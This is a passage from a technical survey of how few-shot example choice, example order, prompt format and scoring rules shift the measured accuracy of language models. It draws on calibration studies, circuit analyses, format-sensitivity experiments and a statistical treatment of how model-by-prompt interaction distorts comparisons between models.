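This may be because the empty input gives a poor estimate of the right threshold, or because some orders spoil the ranking of the test items, which no threshold can fix. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on this. It varied the threshold for several prompts on two models and found that every prompt performed well within some range of thresholds, but that the range differed between prompts and between models.

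They then estimated the dividing line from unlabelled texts of the same kind as the test items. Their method assumes that the model's outputs for each class form a bell-shaped cluster, fits the clusters, and assigns each test item to the likeliest one. These are the results for GPT-2 1.5B with four examples, as mean accuracy with the standard deviation across five random draws in brackets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Cluster method |
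|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.3 (13.7) | 79.9 (10.2) | 90.4 (0.6) |
| AG News | 40.9 (13.0) | 59.9 (6.3) | 67.4 (13.5) |
| Subj | 53.4 (4.9) | 68.0 (8.7) | 74.8 (10.2) |

On SST-2, almost all the variation that remained after contextual calibration came from a badly placed threshold. On AG News and Subj, the cluster method raised accuracy further, but the results still varied by 10 points or more. Either the examples affected how well GPT-2 separated the classes on these datasets, or the method sometimes fitted the wrong clusters. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show the effect of order alone, because each draw changed both the examples and their order.

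Contextual calibration sometimes lowers accuracy. On Subj, it reduced the one-shot accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, from 60.4% to 51.2%. Weber and colleagues found that it reduced average accuracy at every LLaMA and Alpaca size except the smallest. Its effect depended heavily on the rest of the setup, and some of the best results for the smallest models used it. The three biases are well established for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but given these results, an evaluator can't assume that "N/A" correctly measures a newer model's bias.

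Models don't all share one recency rule, since an order that works badly on one model can work well on another. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* ranked the 24 orders of four SST-2 examples by accuracy on each model and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the rankings for GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B. One order scored 88.7% on GPT-2 1.5B and 51.6% on GPT-2 0.8B. Even the six possible patterns of positive and negative labels didn't rank consistently across models.

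### How a left-to-right model takes in order

A GPT-style model has no built-in way to treat its examples as an unordered set. It processes text using causal attention, in which each token's internal representation takes in information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

In the restaurant prompt, the soup example comes first, so the model computes its representation without any information from the other three. The double-charge example comes last, so its representation can draw on all of them. Swapping the two changes what each representation contains. At the final "Sentiment:", the model can use all four examples in either order, but their representations already depend on that order. A plausible conjecture is that pre-training also gives a model little reason to ignore order, because order usually matters in ordinary text.

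Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the effect of causal attention on reading-comprehension questions by putting the passage before or after the question and its answer options. Across 21 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy was 14.7 points lower when the passage came last. In models such as BERT, where tokens draw on text in both directions, the gap was 0.02 points.

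Those models differ from GPT-style ones in other ways, so Ok and Lee also intervened directly. They kept the passage first but blocked the model from using it when processing the answer options, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came after the options, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Five examples in that layout added only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with it was not the main problem.

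These experiments show that causal attention can make order matter a great deal, but they don't measure how much of the variation between example orders comes from it. Reordering four labelled reviews would probably have a smaller effect than reordering a passage and its options, because the reviews largely duplicate each other, while the passage contains information the model needs to assess the options.

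Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, test examples more directly. Chat models usually receive a system prompt with general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou kept five examples in a fixed order and placed them as a block at the start or end of either part. Only the end of the user's message puts the examples after the question.

On MMLU, averaged over ten open models, the three ways of placing examples before the question differed by less than 3 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Placing the examples after the question was 18 to 21 points worse in paired comparisons. The best placement varied by model and task. Qwen 1.5B usually did best with the examples in the system prompt, and Llama 3 70B with them at the start of the user's message. On GSM8K's math problems, however, the Llama model benefited from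 having them after the question.

Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes, causal attention and the tendency of instruction-tuning data to put examples in fixed places, but they tested neither. The MMLU result fits the findings of Ok and Lee, because when the question comes first, the model processes it without access to the examples. Another, simpler possibility is that when the examples come last, the model has to answer right after a solved example instead of right after the question.

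### Attention heads that favour the latest label

The most direct evidence on order comes from tracing the computation inside models. A model has many attention heads, small units that each copy particular information from earlier tokens to later ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced which heads produce the answer in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B). The prompts were lists of short sentences in two classes, often with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao switched off groups of heads, or replaced their outputs with those from a nearly identical prompt, and recorded how the answer changed.

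In the middle layers, some heads copy the class of each example's sentence into the representation of the label that follows it. For example, the representation of a "foo" that follows a complaint then records that the sentence was a complaint. In later layers, about 90 heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the class of the test sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match.

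Other things being equal, the readers give the last matching label in the prompt about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. This would produce a recency bias like GPT-3's, but another group of heads, the "brakes", lowers the probability of whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao switched off 24 brake heads in Qwen3 4B, the model favoured the most recent label.

The strength of an answer can be measured by its margin, the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. A margin of 1 means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Shuffling twelve examples left Qwen3 4B's average margin unchanged, so the two groups of attention heads roughly balance. But on half of the prompts, shuffling moved the margin by more than 1. The average margin was 0.68, so a shift of that size could often reverse the answer.

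The brake heads suppress the correct label as well as the recency bias. Switching them off raised the average margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while switching off 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The brake heads make the model less dependent on example order but also somewhat less confident.

These interventions establish a cause of recency effects in the models Gao and Gao studied. The same cause may explain why a good order for one model is often bad for another. All three models have both groups of heads, but the particular heads and their strengths differ, so different models could do better with different orders, though nobody has tested this. It is also unclear how the brakes arise. Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, but it did not.

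The same work found that answers depend on whether labels repeat. Qwen3 4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label appears twice, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.2 3B. An example that repeats an earlier label can therefore change the answer by giving that label an effect, apart from what the example itself shows about the task.

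These findings come from tasks in which models with no more than 8 billion parameters chose between short labels, with at most twelve examples in most tests. They don't explain why order affects mathematics prompts whose examples are worked solutions, because those prompts have no small set of labels for the model to favour.

### What the examples convey

Examples can help a model even when they don't reliably show which answer goes with which input. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving 16 examples labels drawn at random from the task's own set. They used 26 datasets and six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. Scores were usually no more than 5 points lower than with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and scores remained much higher than with no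 examples.

If the correct labels contributed so little, something else in the examples had to be helping. Min and colleagues looked for it by removing one feature after another, in experiments on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in using examples. The middle column shows what each change would do to the restaurant prompt:

| Change | In the restaurant prompt | Typical loss |
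|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Cold soup may be "Positive" | 0 to 5 points |
| Inputs from unrelated text as well | News sentences replace the reviews | A further 3 to 16 |
| Random English words as labels | "Lamp" and "river" replace the label words | 5 to 16 more than random labels |
| No pairing of inputs and labels | Only the reviews, or only the labels | About all the benefit of examples, or more |

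The examples thus showed the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, and that an answer follows each input. The figures in the table have exceptions. Unrelated inputs hardly affected MetaICL under ordinary scoring, and random words lowered scores by at most 2 points under a reversed scoring rule, which measures how probable the input is given each label and so doesn't require the model to produce the label.

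Random labels are a fairly gentle test, though, because with two classes about half of them are right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples. Random labels also did more harm on some datasets than the average suggests, lowering GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversed labels substantially reduced classification scores. Other studies that Weber and colleagues review found that how much correct labels matter depends on the size of the model and how detailed the instruction is.

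The choice of tasks also matters, because most of the 26 datasets involve familiar problems such as sentiment, paraphrase and common-sense questions. A model that already associates praise with the word "positive" doesn't need examples to learn that. The experiments show that examples can help without teaching the mapping from inputs to labels, but they don't establish whether a model can learn a mapping it doesn't already know.

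### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Researchers distinguish task recognition, in which the model uses a mapping from inputs to labels that it learned in training, from task learning, in which it learns the mapping from the examples in the prompt. The two processes give the same answers on the restaurant prompt as written, but opposite answers if the evaluator swaps the labels.

Task recognition and task learning seem to use partly different components of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies a separate group of attention heads for each. The recognition heads draw more on the labels in the examples, while the learning heads draw more on the test item.

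Swapped labels also make it possible to measure how much each source contributes. Gao and Gao gave base models from the Qwen3 family twelve examples with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then the same examples with the labels exchanged. In both cases they counted the answer that followed the examples as correct. If $N$ is the margin with normal labels and $F$ the margin with exchanged ones, then

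$$R = \frac{N + F}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{N - F}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that comes from the examples, and $P$ is the part that comes from the meanings of the label words. The two add together when the labels are normal and oppose each other when the labels are swapped.

| Model | Normal labels, $N$ | Exchanged labels, $F$ | Examples, $R$ | Word meaning, $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
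| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model the two parts cancel, so exchanging the labels leaves it with no preference on average. In the 8B model the examples clearly outweigh the meanings. This agrees with a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues, which found that only large models follow exchanged labels. Factors other than size also matter, because an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B had much larger values of both $R$ and $P$ but nearly the same ratio between them.

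The margins in the table may also explain why reordering does less damage on familiar tasks. Qwen3 4B's margin was only 1.62 with arbitrary symbols as labels, compared with 5.40 with meaningful words. If shuffling the examples moves the margin by similar amounts in both cases, it will reverse far fewer answers when the labels are meaningful. This explanation is an inference from the margins, and Gao and Gao did not test it directly.

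Even task learning has limits in these models. The labels "foo" and "bar" were invented, so the models must have learned from the prompt which class each one stood for. But the models could already tell the classes themselves apart, such as animals and food. When the rule depended on the third letter of a word or on whether a count was odd or even, the models failed to learn it from any number of examples that Gao and Gao tried, and the relevant distinction could not be read linearly from their internal representations. Inserting a class signal by hand raised accuracy on one such task from 50% to 71%.

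## How much accuracy changes with format and scoring

An evaluator who has fixed the examples and their order must still choose a format and a scoring rule. For models from 2022 and 2023, changing only the format shifted accuracy by several points on a typical task and by more than 70 points on a few. Later work suggests that for instruction-tuned models, much of this variation comes from the scoring rule.

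### Formats that mean the same thing

Measuring the effect of format requires a set of formats that differ without changing the task. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built such a set from a small grammar. Its basic unit is a field,

$$f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle,$$

where $d$ is the field name, $f$ its capitalisation and $s$ the separator between the name and the text. A connector $c$ joins the fields. For lists of answer options, the grammar can also change the numbering (A, a, 1 or I) and the marks around each number, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

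Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields, with the same names, in the same arrangement. Here is the first example of the restaurant prompt in two equivalent formats:

```
Review: The soup came out cold.
Sentiment: Negative
```

```
REVIEW - The soup came out cold. || SENTIMENT - Negative
```

The second format puts the field names in capitals, replaces the colon with a dash, and joins the fields with a double bar instead of a line break. Both fields used the same separator in the first format, so the grammar requires their separators to change together. Other restrictions exclude layouts that few people would write, such as a line break after each field name when the fields share a line.

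Renaming "Sentiment" to "Label", or replacing "Negative" with "bad", would not give an equivalent format, so the grammar covers only part of what an evaluator might vary. However, its formats clearly all specify the same task.

### Finding the best and worst formats

Sclar and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of equivalent formats:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \mathrm{Acc}(f_i) - \min_i \mathrm{Acc}(f_i).$$

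Measuring the exact spread in accuracy across formats takes a lot of compute. With 320 formats and 1,000 test items, the model has to process 320,000 prompts, and most of them test middling formats that don't affect the result. The FormatSpread algorithm treats the search for the best and worst formats as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines with a limited number of plays. Each format is a machine, and each play tests it on a small batch of new items.

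FormatSpread picks the next format by Thompson sampling. It represents what is known about each format's accuracy as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. If format $i$ has produced $S_i$ correct answers on $N_i$ items, this distribution is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\; \beta + N_i - S_i).$$

In each round, the algorithm draws one random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch, and updates that format's counts. It uses half of its budget to search for the best format this way. It then uses the other half to search for the worst format, starting from the counts already collected and testing the format with the lowest draw in each round.

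The starting values are $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 5x/(1-x)$, where $x$ is the accuracy of the task's original format, so every distribution begins with a mean of $x$. The algorithm keeps $\alpha$ at 1.1 or higher. If $x$ is 70%, $\alpha$ is about 11.7. A format that gets 16 of its first 20 items right then has a mean of $(11.7 + 16)/(16.7 + 20)$, or 75%, and one that gets 8 right has a mean of 54%. The better format will usually have the higher draw, so it gets more tests. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so it still sometimes has the highest draw.

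With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread. Splitting the same budget evenly, at 160 items per format, came within 4 points.

A simpler search that keeps making small improvements to one format fails because the effects of small changes don't accumulate in any regular way. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. Accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps in about 33% of chains, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order.

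### Results on Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5

The tests covered 53 tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification. Each task kept the same examples in the same order, so only the format differed. The main experiment tested Llama 2 and Falcon models on ten random formats per task, using one or five examples and log-likelihood scoring.

The median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest spread for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. The spread remained with larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning.

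Testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so the median of 7.5 points is a lower bound. With 320 formats and one example, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points. GPT-3.5, a commercial chat model, had a median spread of 6.4 points with the same number of formats, though its largest spread on any task was 56 points.

Across 500 prompt formats, the median standard deviation in accuracy over 30 tasks was about 4 points. In a rough comparison, that is twice the average sensitivity to example order that Li and colleagues found in newer models.

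Sclar and colleagues also scored GPT-3.5 differently. They had no access to its token probabilities, so they used exact prefix matching, which checks whether the generated text begins with the expected answer. On the open models, this rule produced much larger spreads, with medians from 12 to 28 points depending on the model. GPT-3.5's advantage in stability is therefore probably larger than the difference between the two medians.

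The scoring rule can even reverse which format is better. One task asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Sclar and colleagues report the accuracy of two formats under both rules, apparently for the same model:

| Field names | Log-likelihood scoring | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| "passage:" and "answer:" | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| "passage" and "answer" | 82.6% | 33.2% |

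Removing two colons raised accuracy by 78 points under one rule and lowered it by 28 under the other. The model's probabilities must have systematically favoured wrong labels, as GPT-3's did in the experiments on label bias. Failure to understand the task wouldn't explain an accuracy of 4.3%, because random guessing among four labels would score 25%.

Prefix matching has a different weakness, since a model can write something that is not a valid answer. For the Falcon models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 or higher with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong. For Llama 2, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76. A low score under this rule often means the model didn't answer in the expected form.

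### No single component to blame

Avoiding one separator or phrase would not remove most of the instability. Sclar and colleagues found that the separator after the field name and the numbering style had the most influence individually. But two choices of separator gave clearly different accuracies on only 22% of tasks, and changing the capitalisation never made a clear difference.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, looked for bad template components in tests of 21 models with 0.77 to 70 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. They used four classification datasets: SST-2, DBPedia, AG News and TREC. Their templates also varied the wording around the label, so a review could end in "sentiment: positive" or "It was positive." This gave 216 possible templates for SST-2 and 168 for each of the other datasets.

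Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 35% of the mean. On SST-2 with two examples, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and Falcon 40B averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 17. These figures come from ten templates combined with three sets of examples, so they include some variation from the choice of examples.

Voronov and colleagues found no template component that they could drop from the pool. The phrase "sentiment:" was among the worst for Falcon 40B on average, yet it appeared in that model's best template. "It was" was the best wording for Llama 2 70B but one of the worst for Falcon 40B. More generally, templates failed to transfer between models.

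Contextual calibration raised average accuracy on SST-2 to 88% for Llama 2 70B and 87% for Falcon 40B, but both models still had a deviation of 13 points.

### The objection from rigid scoring

A prompt format can lower a model's score by causing wrong answers or by causing the scoring rule to miss right ones. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that missed right answers account for much of the sensitivity to format that earlier studies reported.

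They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The others were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

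GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into 12 templates. The multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set of templates, and each of the other benchmarks had its own. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers), and requested answer format.

Hua and colleagues then compared two ways of scoring. The first used fixed rules: log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA, and a program that extracts and simplifies the final expression for MATH. SimpleQA had no such rule. The second used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched.

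Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The wording of the templates may explain this. One of them tells the model to reply with "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will give a high probability to "I" as the first word and very little to any option letter. If the scoring rule compares the option letters there, it compares answers the model was unlikely to give at that point. Guessing among four options would also score 25%, so the result fits a failed measurement better than a sudden loss of knowledge.

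The ranking of the models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of templates. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. With four models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking gives 0.8. The last column of this table comes from a separate check by human annotators.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Correlation, fixed rule | Correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
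|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The rise from about 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open models is the headline result and the largest of the set. The ranking of the same four models on GPQA Diamond remained unstable even with the judge.

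The MATH row is the most informative because its fixed scoring rule was already as stable as the judge. The program recognises different ways of writing the same expression, so it rarely misses a right answer. A scoring rule can be stable without using a language model if it accepts the different forms that correct answers take.

For the human check, three students marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 overall. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with each other.

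Their marks also show that stable accuracy can conceal unstable answers. On 27% of all the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. These changes mostly cancel out in the average. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions were unstable. Suppose that the model had an even chance on each of them under any template, independently of the rest. Over the 1,172 questions of the full test set, the standard deviation between templates would be

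$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.25}{1172}} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5 points. This is the deviation that the judge gave for Gemma 2. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 50 marked questions, but it suggests that no template was better than the others in general. The templates just changed the answers to different questions.

### Limits of the objection

Every model in the study was instruction-tuned, while most models in the earlier format studies were base models. A judge is harder to use on base models because they may not answer the question at all.

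Hua and colleagues also did not test the choice or order of examples separately. On MATH, accuracy stayed steady when the examples and template changed together, but this doesn't isolate the effect of either. The study therefore doesn't refute the results on example order.

The multiple-choice comparison changes both how leniently the evaluator reads an answer and how the model gives it, because only the judge reads a full written response. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own way.

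A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so its decisions could depend on how that prompt is worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense* for 25 judges on 880 items. They had each judge decide every item under two instructions with the same meaning, and also repeat an identical instruction so that they could subtract random variation. Rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by 5.7 points when deciding whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

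These figures probably overstate the problem for Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to check for a match. They also gave the judge the same instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so the wording of those instructions can't explain differences between templates. The choice of judge did matter in one case. On ARC-Challenge, the deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

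### Why equivalent wordings give different outputs

Better scoring doesn't explain why a model responds differently to two prompts with the same meaning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this through the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. If the states are close together, a first-order approximation gives

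$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the difference is then at most about

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert.$$

Two prompts are certain to give nearly the same probability if this product is small. Liu and Chu found that eleven models with at most 4 billion weights moved equivalent prompts apart. An image classifier gradually brings pictures of the same kind of object together, and doing the same with equivalent prompts would make the product small. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers,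 but not enough to keep the product small.

The difference can be small even when its upper bound is large, and the approximation is doubtful when the hidden states are far apart. Liu and Chu therefore also ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer differed between prompts by an average of 2.49 without this replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73, the last a factor of about 2.

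This shows that the distance between the states contributes to the difference in output. This is unsurprising, because copying one prompt's state into the other's computation almost guarantees that the rest of the two computations will be more alike. The experiment doesn't show why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart. Liu and Chu suggest that the models learn each wording separately, but they did not test this by changing the training.

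The theory also concerns the probability of one token, which can change while the chosen answer stays the same. For example, a template that prompts for a full sentence will lower the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" together, but their ranking may not change. Liu and Chu found that in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. The template's effect could reflect changes in how the model would phrase its answer as well as in which answer it would choose.

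### Dividing the variation between model and scoring

For instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, most of the variation between templates under log-likelihood scoring disappears when a judge reads the full response. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the variance (the squared standard deviation) fell by more than 99%. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, from 2023, and the variance fell by about 98% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 94% for Mistral 7B. These percentages are upper estimates of the effect of scoring alone, because the models could also write out their answers.

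The same division doesn't apply to base models with examples in the prompt. In their log-likelihood tests, Sclar and colleagues put the label directly after the last field name in every example and scored the answer in that same position, so the requested and scored forms of an answer mostly matched. The median spread of 7.5 points came from changes in the probabilities the model gave the labels, so it is largely due to the model, even if a better threshold could have recovered some of the accuracy. Prefix matching raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, and much of that increase is probably due to scoring.

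The effect of format is least settled for instruction-tuned models that are given examples. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates one example from the next. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B, 29 for Gemma 2 9B and 46 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure depends heavily on its worst result, 33% with a question mark, since its average over all 30 characters was 69%. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy varied by only 2 to 10 points for the four open models tested.

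Su and colleagues used a standard evaluation library without a judge, so some of the lost points may be right answers that the library failed to recognise. But stating in the prompt which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on MMLU from 50% to 64%. That instruction doesn't help the model with the form of its answer, so it is more likely that the model had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began, which is a fault in the model rather than in the scoring.

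The newest measurements suggest that the model's own share of the accuracy change is small for some leading systems but not for others. *Brittlebench* tested eight instruction-tuned models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, giving them no examples and asking them to answer with a letter. For each kind of change, it reports the drop in accuracy from the original prompt to the worst variant. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Adding stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered it by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 for GPT-5 and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The figures do not separate wrong letters from unreadable answers, so even the 21.6-point drop can't be attributed entirely to the model.

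## How prompt variation distorts comparisons between models

A prompt can suit one model better than another. Evaluators who know that scores depend on the prompt often give every model the same one so that none gets an easier prompt, but this doesn't remove the advantage.

### What a shared prompt cancels

Let $S_{m,p}$ be the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$, where a prompt is a complete choice of examples, order and format. Like the earlier sum for example sets and orders, it splits into parts:

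$$S_{m,p} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{m,p} + \varepsilon_{m,p}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is the model's general strength, and $\beta_p$ is how much the prompt raises or lowers scores in general. The model-by-prompt interaction, $\gamma_{m,p}$, is the part of the score due to the prompt suiting this model more or less than it suits other models. The last term is sampling error from the finite set of test items.

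Subtracting the score of model B from that of model A, with the same prompt, gives

$$S_{A,p} - S_{B,p} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{A,p} - \gamma_{B,p}) + (\varepsilon_{A,p} - \varepsilon_{B,p}).$$

The prompt effect $\beta_p$ cancels, but the interaction does not. Here is an invented case without sampling error, in percent:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 66 | 70 |
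| Model B | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| A's lead | 6 | −2 | 2 |

Prompt 1 is easier by 4 points on average, which does not affect the gap between the models. The interaction between model and prompt is only 2 points in each cell, but it is large enough that A leads by 6 points with one prompt and B leads with the other.

### How much a 3-point lead is worth

For an illustrative calculation, suppose that two models each score about 70% on 1,000 test items, and that the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points for each model. The sampling error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or 1.45 points. If all these errors are independent, the difference between the models on one prompt has a standard deviation of

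$$\sqrt{2 \times 3^2 + 2 \times 1.45^2} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

Averaging over ten prompts divides the variance of the interaction by ten. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of test items, because every prompt uses the same 1,000. The deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3^2}{10} + 2 \times 1.45^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

A 3-point lead on one prompt is therefore weak evidence. If the models were equally good on average, one would still lead by 3 points or more 52% of the time with one prompt and 22% of the time with ten. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a lead would have to be about 9.2 points with one prompt or 4.8 with ten.

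An ordinary significance test misses the problem because it accounts only for sampling error. In this example, any gap above 4 points would count as significant, but two equally good models would differ by that much on a single prompt 39% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

A larger test set would help very little, because even with unlimited items the deviation for one prompt would only fall from 4.7 to 4.2 points. The assumption that sampling errors are independent also matters little. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so part of the error cancels, but a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would only reduce the deviation to 4.5 points.

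### How much of the prompt effect models share

The value of a shared prompt depends on how large $\beta$ is compared with $\gamma$. An evaluator can estimate this by running two models on the same set of prompts and correlating their scores. If both models vary by similar amounts and sampling error is small, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2}.$$

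Testing two models on the same random prompt, instead of a separate one for each, multiplies the prompt-related standard deviation of the gap between their scores by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores across prompts. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce this deviation by about two-thirds, and a correlation of 0.2 by only about a tenth.

For the order of examples, the correlation of 0.05 between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B implies that giving both models the same order does almost nothing to stabilize the gap between them. The larger model's accuracy on SST-2 hardly varied, so the ranking of its orders may be mostly noise. But the conclusion would hold even if the models agreed perfectly on which orders were best, because a difference in sensitivity to order is also an interaction between model and prompt. The smaller model's accuracy varied so much more that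 the gap would still vary by about 10 points.

An evaluator who tests only one example order can rank two models backwards. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 model averaged 74.5% on SST-2 and the 1.5-billion one averaged 66.8%, over five example sets in 24 orders each. Yet on one order, the larger model led by 37 points.

Formats transfer a little better. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked how often the one that was worse on one model was also worse on another. Chance would give 50%. The figures in the second column are theirs, and the correlations are a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores:

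| Models | Same format worse on both | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B | 56% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 57% | 0.23 |
| Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version | 61% | 0.34 |

Taken at face value, the measured correlations imply that using the same format for both models would reduce the prompt-related deviation of the gap between their scores by 10% to 19%. The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because many pairs of formats have nearly equal scores, so sampling error can change which one scores worse.

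Voronov and colleagues asked a more practical question, whether a template that works well on one model will also work well on another. They ran 30 random templates on 19 base models, with the same two examples each time, and listed each model's ten best. These were all fairly good templates, since the tenth-best reached about 90% of the best one's accuracy on average. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of templates in both divided by the number in either. If two lists share $k$ templates, this is

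$$\frac{k}{20-k}.$$

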